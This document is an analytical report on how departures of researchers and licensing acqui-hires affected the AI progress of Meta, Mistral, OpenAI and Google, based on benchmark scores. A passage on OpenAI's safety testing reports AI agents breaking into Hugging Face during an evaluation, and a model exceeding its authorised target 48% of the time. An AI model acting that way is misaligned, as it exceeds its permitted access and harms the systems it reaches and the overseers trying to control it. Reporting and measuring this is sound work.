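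Scores from Epoch AI give the following record for the models that beat Meta's previous best:

| Meta model | Release date | ECI | Point gap | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 18 July 2023 | 113.57 | 12.6 | at least 126 days |
| Llama 3-70B | 18 April 2024 | 122.56 | 5.1 | 401 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.97 | 1.0 | 33 days |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 April 2025 | 133.03 | 11.6 | 206 days |
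| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.56 | 6.0 | 141 days |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.33 | 8.2 | 210 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.16 | 7.3 | 181 days |

Meta nearly caught up between July 2023 and July 2024 without Lample and Lacroix, partly because the frontier moved slowly. The record rose by only 3.8 points in that year, while Meta's best score rose by 15.4. Meta also had a lot of compute, and Llama 3.1-405B was almost six times as large as Llama 2-70B. The result shows that Meta could make up for any loss of talent, but not that there was no loss.

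Meta had not slowed down by the time of Llama 4, although the table makes that release look like a collapse. Its best score rose by 4.1 points in the eight and a half months after Llama 3.1, or 5.8 points a year. Epoch found almost exactly the same pace, 6 points a year, for the frontier of non-reasoning models. The overall record rose by 14.6 points in those eight and a half months because other labs had begun to train models to reason.

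### Why Llama 4 was so far behind

Maverick scored 11.6 points less than the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning training, scored 4.6 points more than Maverick and 7 points less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a rough estimate, then, the lack of reasoning training explains about 60% of Maverick's gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 differ in other ways too, but two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show a similar difference. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.12 in December 2024, level with Maverick. Twenty-five days later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which scored 6.6 points more.

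Meta's design choices probably explain much of the rest. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of what Meta disclosed, describes Llama 4 as the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, a design that contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Llama 4 Maverick had 400 billion parameters but used 17 billion for each token, whereas Llama 3.1-405B used all 405 billion.

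A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model two years older. So Meta was using a cheap model to compete. The sum leaves out the cost of Behemoth, a much larger model with 288 billion active parameters, whose outputs Meta used to help train Maverick. Behemoth was still in training when Llama 4 came out, and Epoch's data from September 2026 include no score for it. If Meta had finished and released it, the gap might have been smaller.

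A small compute budget only partly explains Maverick's score, however. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 9 points higher with less than twice as much compute, by Epoch's estimate. Even without reasoning training, DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 beat Maverick by 4 points.

Llama 4's later training did include reinforcement learning, between a light stage of training on example answers and another on preferences, but Meta didn't use it to produce a model that works through problems at length. Meta also worked on letting its models accept longer inputs. Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, could in principle take in 10 million tokens at once, though the cloud company Cloudflare at first offered its customers only 131,000.

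### Could the lost researchers have prevented it?

Someone who blames the departures could reply that a lab that had lost the people best at judging what to try next would likely be late to reasoning models. Llama 3 might have succeeded on ideas from the researchers who left, and those ideas might have run out by 2025. The LLaMA authors left gradually, which fits this explanation.

But five of the LLaMA authors who had left Meta were together at Mistral, and Mistral was also late to reasoning models. It released its first, Magistral, in June 2025, nine months after OpenAI's first and two months after Llama 4. Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, trailed the best model by 11.7 points, almost exactly as much as Maverick had. This is the best available evidence against a delayed effect of the departures, but it isn't conclusive. Mistral had far less compute for experiments, so the same people might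 have moved sooner at Meta, and six other LLaMA authors had left for places other than Mistral.

The timing of other exits doesn't fit that explanation well either. Several people had left Meta's AI teams by April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). One of them, Erik Meijer, suggested that the timing might simply follow Meta's yearly performance reviews. In July, Meta released the model that came within a point of the frontier.

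Meta's leaders acted as though the trouble was organisational. After Llama 4, the company split its AI division in two to release products faster, according to Maginative. That summer it began what Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. It set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and filled it partly through an expensive recruiting campaign. However, new managers have a motive to blame the old arrangements. The organisational explanation also overlaps with the one about reasoning models, since a badly run lab could be slow to take them up.

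The overhaul worked fairly quickly. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the new group's first model, a reasoning model, about eight months after the work began. How close it came to the frontier is uncertain. Muse Spark was 6 points and 141 days behind in Epoch's September scores, but 2.6 points and 62 days behind in an earlier set.

Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, too late for Epoch's September data. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the larger version scored 56 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Meta trained it in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. New staff, new management and new compute all arrived within about a year, so nobody outside Meta can say which mattered most. But the model's score shows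 that a company as rich as Meta can return to the frontier, or very near it, without most of the people who started its language models.

### How Mistral passed Meta and then fell behind

| Mistral model | Release date | ECI | Meta's best that day | Best from any lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 111.79 | 113.57 | 126.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 118.04 | 113.57 | 126.19 |
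| Mistral Large | 26 February 2024 | 120.97 | 113.57 | 126.19 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 127.50 | 128.97 | 130.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | 135.33 | 133.03 | 147.06 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 142.51 | 152.56 | 161.71 |

Mistral's first model is the strongest sign that Meta lost something when the founders left. Mistral 7B scored 13.4 points higher than Llama 2-7B, a similarly sized model Meta had released ten weeks earlier, and came within 2 points of Llama 2-70B, which was ten times as large. LLaMA's main aim had been to get strong performance from small models, and four of its authors were now doing that better at Mistral than their successors were at Meta. In December, Mixtral outperformed every model Meta had released.

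Meta regained the lead in April 2024 with Llama 3, whose smallest version beat Mistral 7B by 4.5 points. The Information reported that the 70-billion-parameter version ranked first among open models on a leaderboard run by the research group LMSYS. If Mistral's founders had stayed at Meta, the company might have had models of that quality sooner, though by no more than about four to seven months based on these dates. The delay may have been shorter, because the credible intervals for the 2023 models are wide and Meta may have had better models in training that winter.

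Mistral came closest to the frontier with Mistral Large 2, which was released a day after Llama 3.1-405B and scored 2.5 points behind the best model and 1.5 behind Meta. It has lost ground ever since. In April 2026, Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind the best model, and OpenAI's o1 had passed its score 16 months earlier. As its name suggests, Medium 3.5 may not be the best Mistral can do, and Epoch doesn't score every Mistral model. For example, its data include the small version of Magistral but not the medium one.

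The gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out eight days before Mistral Medium 3.5 and scored 8.5 points higher.

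Lack of money is the most likely reason Mistral fell behind the frontier. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Anthropic raised about thirty times as much in its May 2026 round. Talent and a good start took Mistral to within a few points of the frontier when frontier models were improving slowly, but they weren't enough to keep it there.

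Mistral is no longer a close competitor of the frontier labs, but it matters more in Europe than you would expect from its scores. It is the only European-owned developer among those whose 2025 and 2026 models appear in Epoch's data. A European government or company that doesn't want to depend on American or Chinese models therefore has few alternatives.

### Did Mistral's open models speed up anyone else?

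No Mistral model has held the ECI record, so removing them all would not change when any record was set. If Mistral sped up progress, it must have done so by putting pressure on other labs or through what it gave away.

Mistral released its first model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. But Meta had released Llama 2 for commercial use two months earlier, so Mistral can't have been the reason Meta opened its models. Without Mistral's Mixtral, the best open model in Epoch's data that winter would have been 01.AI's Yi-34B, a Chinese model that scored one point lower. Llama 3 passed both in April.

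Mistral also publishes methods that closed labs keep secret, including ones that failed. Rastogi and colleagues tried giving a model partial credit for computer programs that passed only some of their tests. Training went faster, but the finished model did 2% worse on a programming benchmark. Other labs can now skip that experiment. The same paper shows that Mistral also benefited from another lab's work. In one experiment, the team trained Mistral Medium 3 on worked solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had generated, then applied reinforcement learning, and reached about R1's level in mathematics and programming. So by 2025, Mistral was learning at least as much from open models as others were learning from Mistral. Its releases probably gave developers cheap, capable small models some months sooner, with little effect on the pace at the frontier.

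## Did the 2024 departures slow OpenAI?

The 2024 departures probably delayed OpenAI by a few months at most. It released the first reasoning models that September and has been first or second on the ECI ever since. Its research on controlling future, more powerful AI suffered much more. OpenAI closed the team responsible and, by several insiders' accounts, had never given it the promised compute.

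### Who left over safety

| Who | Left in 2024 | Role at OpenAI | Over safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Chief scientist; co-led the Superalignment team | Unclear |
| Jan Leike | May | Co-led the Superalignment team | Yes, by his own account |
| John Schulman | August | Helped to lead post-training; head of alignment science | He said not |
| Mira Murati | September | Chief technology officer | No sign of it |
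| Bob McGrew | September | Chief research officer | No sign of it |
| Barret Zoph | September | Vice president of research | No sign of it |

Leike gave the clearest reasons for leaving, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Schulman also went to Anthropic to work on alignment, but he told colleagues that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder departs for rival Anthropic*. About six months later he moved to Murati's startup, Fortune (2025) reported. That move fits his stated wish to return to hands-on technical work at least as well as it fits alarm about OpenAI.

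The September exits should not be counted as part of a safety protest. McGrew was the executive who told the Superalignment team that OpenAI was refusing its requests for extra compute, and Murati helped make those decisions, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Zoph was among several people who returned to OpenAI from Murati's company in January 2026.

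Former employees' silence is weak evidence about their motives, though, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

Less senior safety researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. That August, he estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up" to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. His estimate is rough, and he had already left when most of the others did. In May, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering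 wound* (Goldman, 2024) reported that "many dozens" of employees still worked on AI safety. The two figures are compatible if most of those dozens worked on the safety of current products.

### Why a decline might take years to show

After Sutskever's exit, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Is OpenAI OK?* that OpenAI might already be in decline without anyone noticing. In 2020 it had far fewer resources than Google or Meta, but it had research taste, meaning good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and it chose to scale up language models just as that began to work. Gwern attributed this taste to Sutskever, Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and a few others, most of whom had left by 2024.

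Once everyone knew that scaling worked, however, continuing to scale depended less on taste than on money, which OpenAI now had. The company could therefore grow richer and release better models for years before "finally missing The Next Big Thing". Gwern assumed that OpenAI had settled its plans for GPT-5 before the November 2023 crisis, and wondered whether it had enough ideas for a GPT-6. He offered Baidu as a warning, because the Chinese company didn't go on to lead the field even though its researchers had published the first modern paper on scaling laws.

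He also thought that driving out safety researchers would eventually hurt capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety work and made ChatGPT possible, so a lab that loses these researchers may also miss out on the next useful method.

One objection is that future progress may depend mostly on engineering and data. Gwern replied that OpenAI might well reach AGI by brute force, but not necessarily first, because a lab without research taste will recognise a better method only after someone else has shown that it works.

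The argument is hard to test because it predicts early success. Gwern describes two possible worlds, one in which OpenAI is fine and one in which it is dying unnoticed, and asks which of them the news fits better. In terms of probability,

new odds of decline = old odds × P(news if declining) / P(news if healthy).

Suppose someone thought in September 2024 that OpenAI was equally likely to be healthy or in decline. If a good year had a 90% chance if OpenAI was healthy and an 80% chance if it was declining, seeing one would lower the probability of decline only from 50% to 47%. Stronger evidence should come from whether OpenAI still led once its pre-crisis plans had run out, and from which lab found the next important method.

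### OpenAI's lead since May 2024

Of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI. It held first place for 596 of the 635 days between the first of those records and the last. The size of its lead varied a good deal, as scores from Epoch AI show:

| Date | OpenAI's new model | ECI | Best from another lab | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
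| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.51 | 2.3 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | 6.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.16 | 7.5 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | 2.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | Grok 4, 146.91 | 3.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | 2.0 |
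| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.93 | 5.8 |

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, and o1-mini, the smaller model, scored slightly higher. Half of the ten records belong to "Pro" models, which use extra computing on each answer. Without the Pro models, some of the leads would have been very small (the ordinary GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by a quarter of a point), but the same company would have been first on every day.

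OpenAI's lead didn't shrink steadily after the 2024 departures, which is evidence against a slow decline. In April 2026, almost two years after Sutskever left, the lead was the largest since o1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place 47 days later, by 0.8 points. The two models' credible intervals overlap almost completely, so the result shows that Anthropic had caught up rather than that OpenAI had fallen behind.

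Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI regained the lead in September with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. OpenAI's lead was also about 2 points in the week Sutskever left, so by that comparison the departures did not slow OpenAI. But compared with September 2024, just before Murati, McGrew and Zoph left, its lead has shrunk by 4.6 points, or about four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

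Neither starting point is quite fair. Starting in May credits OpenAI with the jump to reasoning models, which one of the people who left had helped start. Starting in September treats a head start as normal, even though competitors would have copied the method no matter who stayed at OpenAI. Four months is therefore better treated as a generous upper limit than as an estimate.

Growth in compute could be hiding some of the damage from the departures, as Gwern expected. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, and bigger training runs can make up for weaker methods.

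### Who started the reasoning models, and did they stay?

Reasoning models were the next major advance after GPT-4, and OpenAI developed them first. This is evidence against Gwern's argument only if the people who developed them stayed at OpenAI.

TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* dates the breakthrough, code-named Strawberry, to 2023. Altman has written that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor drove the first ideas together with Ilya Sutskever and Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper. Altman had reason to praise the people who stayed, so his credit to Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, is more believable. Of the four, only Sutskever left in 2024, and Pachocki succeeded him as chief scientist.

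OpenAI's published credits for o1 show a similar pattern. Of the six senior people who left, only Sutskever is among the 21 "foundational contributors". Murati, McGrew and Zoph are listed as executives. Seven others led the research, including Pachocki, Sidor, Kaiser and Jerry Tworek, who was in overall charge.

Leike and Schulman aren't in the credits, but they had contributed to earlier work on reasoning. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution, lists them and Sutskever among its ten authors. This supports Gwern's point that safety researchers are useful for capabilities too.

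Sutskever also stopped working on o1 before he resigned. Kahn's sources said he never returned to work after the November 2023 crisis. OpenAI therefore spent the last ten months before o1-preview's release turning the idea into a product without him. But it still had Murati, McGrew and Zoph, who left 13 days after the release, so o1 isn't evidence of how OpenAI would manage without them.

The history of o1 is better evidence about the earlier departures. Kaplan, Christiano and Amodei, three of the people whose taste Gwern credited for OpenAI's success, had left by 2021. Two years later, researchers who had stayed or joined since then found the most important new method since GPT-3. OpenAI evidently had more people with good judgement than those Gwern listed.

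Some of the people behind o1 have since left. Meta hired at least two of the 21 foundational contributors, Shengjia Zhao and Trapit Bansal, in 2025. Tworek resigned in January 2026 after nearly seven years. OpenAI set three more records within four months of his resignation, though he may have helped with the work behind them.

### Signs that something was wrong

Tworek thinks OpenAI no longer has room for risky basic research because measures such as user growth come first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Several former colleagues agree. A Financial Times investigation based on ten current and former employees, summarised by TechBriefly (2026), found that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, one former senior employee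 recalled that anyone outside the main projects felt like "a second-class citizen".

These accounts are the best support for Gwern's argument, because they describe the process he predicted rather than its results. But people who have just quit aren't neutral, and OpenAI also built GPT-3 by focusing on a few big projects.

Pretraining was a more visible problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the project intended to produce GPT-5 was behind schedule and very expensive. OpenAI released the resulting model two months later as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.63, about 5 points below o1, which was ten weeks older. That comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training. A better comparison is with an update to V3 that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with much less compute, released 25 days after GPT-4.5. The two models scored within 0.6 points of each other.

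The departures are a poor explanation for this trouble. A model released in February 2025 must have been in preparation well before the September exits, and perhaps before Sutskever left. Meta was also struggling with a giant model, Behemoth, at about the same time. Bigger pretraining runs may have been giving smaller returns everywhere, and OpenAI already had a better method, training models to reason.

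OpenAI did come late to one important development, the coding agents that Anthropic popularised in 2025. If Gwern's prediction has come true anywhere, it is here. The company that gained was the one he had expected researchers with vision to join. OpenAI still trails in this area, but not by much:

| Measure | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, September 2026 | 166 | 164 |
| ECI for software engineering, September 2026 | 164 | 167 |
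| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, September 2026 | 67 | 70 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, September 2026 | 61 | 66 |
| GDPx, November 2026 | 19.3% | 16.4% |

GPT-6 Astra, the model whose existence Gwern had doubted, looks less impressive on the two indexes in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) than on the ECI. On the Intelligence Index, it only matched OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5 points higher in November and came second to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

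GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's best model scored 10.9%, and warns that some models lose points because their safety filters block certain tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also top the ECI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In late 2026, OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic and ahead of everyone else, so it does not appear to have declined.

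OpenAI's models have also produced new mathematics. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes algorithms OpenAI published in October. They multiply integers and compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. In November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform can be computed in about n√(log n) operations in the standard linear-circuit model, and that it cannot be done in fewer.

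These results came two years or more after most of the departures, too late to be explained by projects that the departing researchers had nearly finished. Because the results come from strong models, they partly overlap with the evidence from test scores. They can't show whether OpenAI's human researchers will recognise the next important method.

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI more capable than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". About a day after Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members.

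Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised compute. One complained that nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That share could fit the third schedule, but OpenAI closed the team in its first year, before most of the compute would have been due.

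In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people trying to control AI more capable than they are. But the lack of compute prevented more ambitious work.

The departures and the decline of this research reinforced each other. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after the November 2023 crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One said they had existed from the start. The shortage then contributed to Leike's resignation, and the team ended immediately afterward. A safety researcher's departure may therefore affect the lab's models less than it affects colleagues who depend on that person's standing.

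OpenAI later closed other safety teams. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left, and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Joshua Achiam, who headed Mission Alignment, became chief futurist and has since left too. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, also joined Anthropic, and more safety staff resigned or were dismissed later in 2026.

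### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theories about how to control future ones. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee that month and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

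OpenAI does a lot of this kind of safety work. The o1 credits list dozens of people who trained the model to behave safely, tested it for dangerous abilities or tried to make it misbehave. Kokotajlo himself said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. Closing a team therefore removed less research than its headcount suggests, though people spread across a company have neither a shared budget nor a leader to argue for one.

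OpenAI used the testing approach after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is a large improvement on a real danger, but OpenAI wrote the test only after the break-in. Superalignment was meant to solve such problems before models became too capable for people to correct their mistakes afterwards.

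## What happens when large companies take the founders back?

Taking founders back probably speeds up AI development a little in the short run, because it moves skilled people from startups that are short of compute to companies that have plenty. But the buyer may not keep them for long. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI less than two years later. In the longer run, such deals could slow development by removing a startup that would have become a serious competitor.

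### How a licensing acqui-hire works

In a licensing acqui-hire, the buyer pays a startup for a licence to use its technology, such as its models or chip designs. The shareholders keep their shares, whereas in an ordinary acquisition the buyer would purchase them and own the company. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others.

The buyer also offers jobs to the founders and the staff it wants, and it may pay the startup not to object. Microsoft paid $620 million to license the models of Inflection AI, a chatbot company, and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

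The startup can use the licence fee to pay its investors, who now hold shares in a company that has lost many of the people they backed. Inflection did this with Microsoft's money. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that the AI startup Poolside plans to pass on its entire $6 billion fee to investors by the end of 2027.

The company left behind still has a name, a product, some customers and the rest of the staff, often under a new chief executive. The law firm Torys (2026) describes many of these companies as "hollowed-out entities" that no longer have the people they need to compete.

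The structure also helps the buyer avoid merger review, because on paper it has only licensed some technology and hired some people. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the government and wait before completing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that the test under antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control.

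Avoiding a review saves time, which matters when models improve so quickly. At the frontier's recent pace, the ECI record would rise by about 7 points while a company waited six months for approval. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, reports that an acqui-hire could let Nvidia take Reflection's staff and technology without a lengthy review, though the talks were at an early stage.

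### The main deals

| Startup and buyer | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | What became of the startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Chief executive Mustafa Suleyman and about 70% of staff | Stayed independent and turned to business customers |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | About $25 million, plus hiring bonuses | Founders and about 66% of staff | Carried on without its founders |
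| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 20% of staff | Stopped building large models; bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and some researchers | Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | Founder Jonathan Ross and top engineers | Independent, valued at $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
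| Essential AI, Nvidia | June 2026 | – | The team, including chief executive Ashish Vaswani | Lost the team that built its models |
| Poolside, Nvidia | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Job offers to 109 staff; the three founders stayed | Independent, valued at $12 billion before the investment |

The figures for the Adept and Windsurf payments and for Inflection's staff come from *The Acqui-Hire Map*, a list on the recruitment site FastAIJobs, and are less reliable than the rest. Axios gives no price for the Essential AI deal, which it treats as part of the expected consolidation of startups.

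Researchers who wrote the transformer paper had co-founded three of these companies: Adept, Character.AI and Essential AI. But only Character.AI's founders returned to the company they had left. The other buyers gained people whom a competitor had trained or who had never worked at a frontier lab.

A startup can lose much of its value when a large company licenses its technology and hires its people. Eight months after Nvidia paid $20 billion in such a deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, investors valued what remained of Groq at about a sixth of that. Poolside kept its founders, and its remaining business was valued at twice the licence fee in its deal with Nvidia. That valuation is weaker evidence of Poolside's worth because Nvidia agreed to it as part of the deal.

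Some large companies buy a stake in the founder's company instead of licensing its technology. Meta invested about $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI operations, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general.

### Character.AI from start to finish

Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release their chatbot. Their company, Character.AI, had no revenue when it raised $150 million in March 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. Its chatbots played fictional characters and celebrities, but the founders wanted to build more than entertainment. *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Shazeer said the company was betting that its new models would bring it closer to AGI. Later in 2023, Character.AI was reportedly discussing an investment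 at a valuation of more than $5 billion, but the deal never happened.

Google announced its deal with Character.AI on 2 August 2024. Shazeer owned 30–40% of the startup and made an estimated $750 million to $1 billion from the deal. Google appointed him a technical lead of Gemini, alongside Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals.

Two months later Character.AI, which had hoped to compete with Google, stopped developing large language models. The interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said it had become "insanely expensive to train frontier models", according to Benzinga. His successor, Karandeep Anand, said the company had also given up on AGI and now relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama, Futurism reported.

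Meanwhile, several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using Character.AI (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Disney hired Anand in September, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

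Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, blames Google for gutting Character.AI, though he accepts that the company had problems before the deal. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. Losing the founders probably made a recovery less likely, but Character.AI might well have failed even if they had stayed.

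At the bankruptcy auction, a buyer bid more than $32 million for the app, brand and models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, and the sale included 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims. The two bids came to about 2% of what Google had paid and still needed a court's approval in early December.

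Google was mostly paying for people. Its licence was also non-exclusive, and although technology loses value in two years and bankrupt companies sell cheaply, those factors seem unlikely to explain a price difference of more than a hundredfold.

### Did Google get its money's worth?

Google improved relative to its competitors after Shazeer returned. In May 2024, three months before the deal, its best model scored 1.6 points lower on the ECI than the best model from any other lab. In November 2025, its best model scored 2.8 points higher. That 4.4-point gain equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

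Shazeer's return was worth at most four months to Google, and that limit is very generous because it includes the effects of everything else that went well at the company, such as merging its two AI labs. Google also didn't stay in front while he was there. By April 2026, two months before he left, it was at least 5.8 points behind OpenAI.

The deal could still have made sense for Google. Its parent company took in $2.7 billion in revenue about every three and a half days in 2022, so even a few weeks' progress might have been worth the price. Two years is also long enough to contribute to several generations of models, though Siegler calls the deal a complete failure because Google got less than two years of Shazeer's work.

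Research on other industries suggests that researchers are harder to keep and often become less productive after their company is acquired. Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity*, followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. They compared inventors whose companies had already been bought with inventors whose companies would be bought later. This comparison accounts for the possibility that companies that are bought may differ from those that aren't.

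Acquisitions lowered inventor retention by 13.5% over five years. The inventors' patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 35%. It fell more among those who stayed with the buyer, especially if their expertise was closely tied to the acquired company. Older inventors and those who worked in the buyer's fields did better.

By that pattern, Shazeer should have been one of the easiest people to absorb, because he had worked at Google for two decades. However, Verginer and colleagues studied only outright acquisitions, and patents are a poor measure of work on language models. A licensing acqui-hire also lets the buyer choose whom to take, which should make absorption easier, but founders who have just made a fortune can afford to leave again.

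Like Shazeer, Barret Zoph left a second time. He had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026, and he left again that June. But the acqui-hire may have had little to do with Shazeer's second exit. Two days after Shazeer announced it, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic could both offer shares in companies about to list on the stock market, so Google was at a disadvantage even in keeping researchers who had never left.

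### Does the deal remove a rival?

None of the startups in the table ever held the ECI record, so their disappearance didn't directly delay the frontier. If the startups' researchers then speed up a leading lab's work by even a month, the frontier advances sooner.

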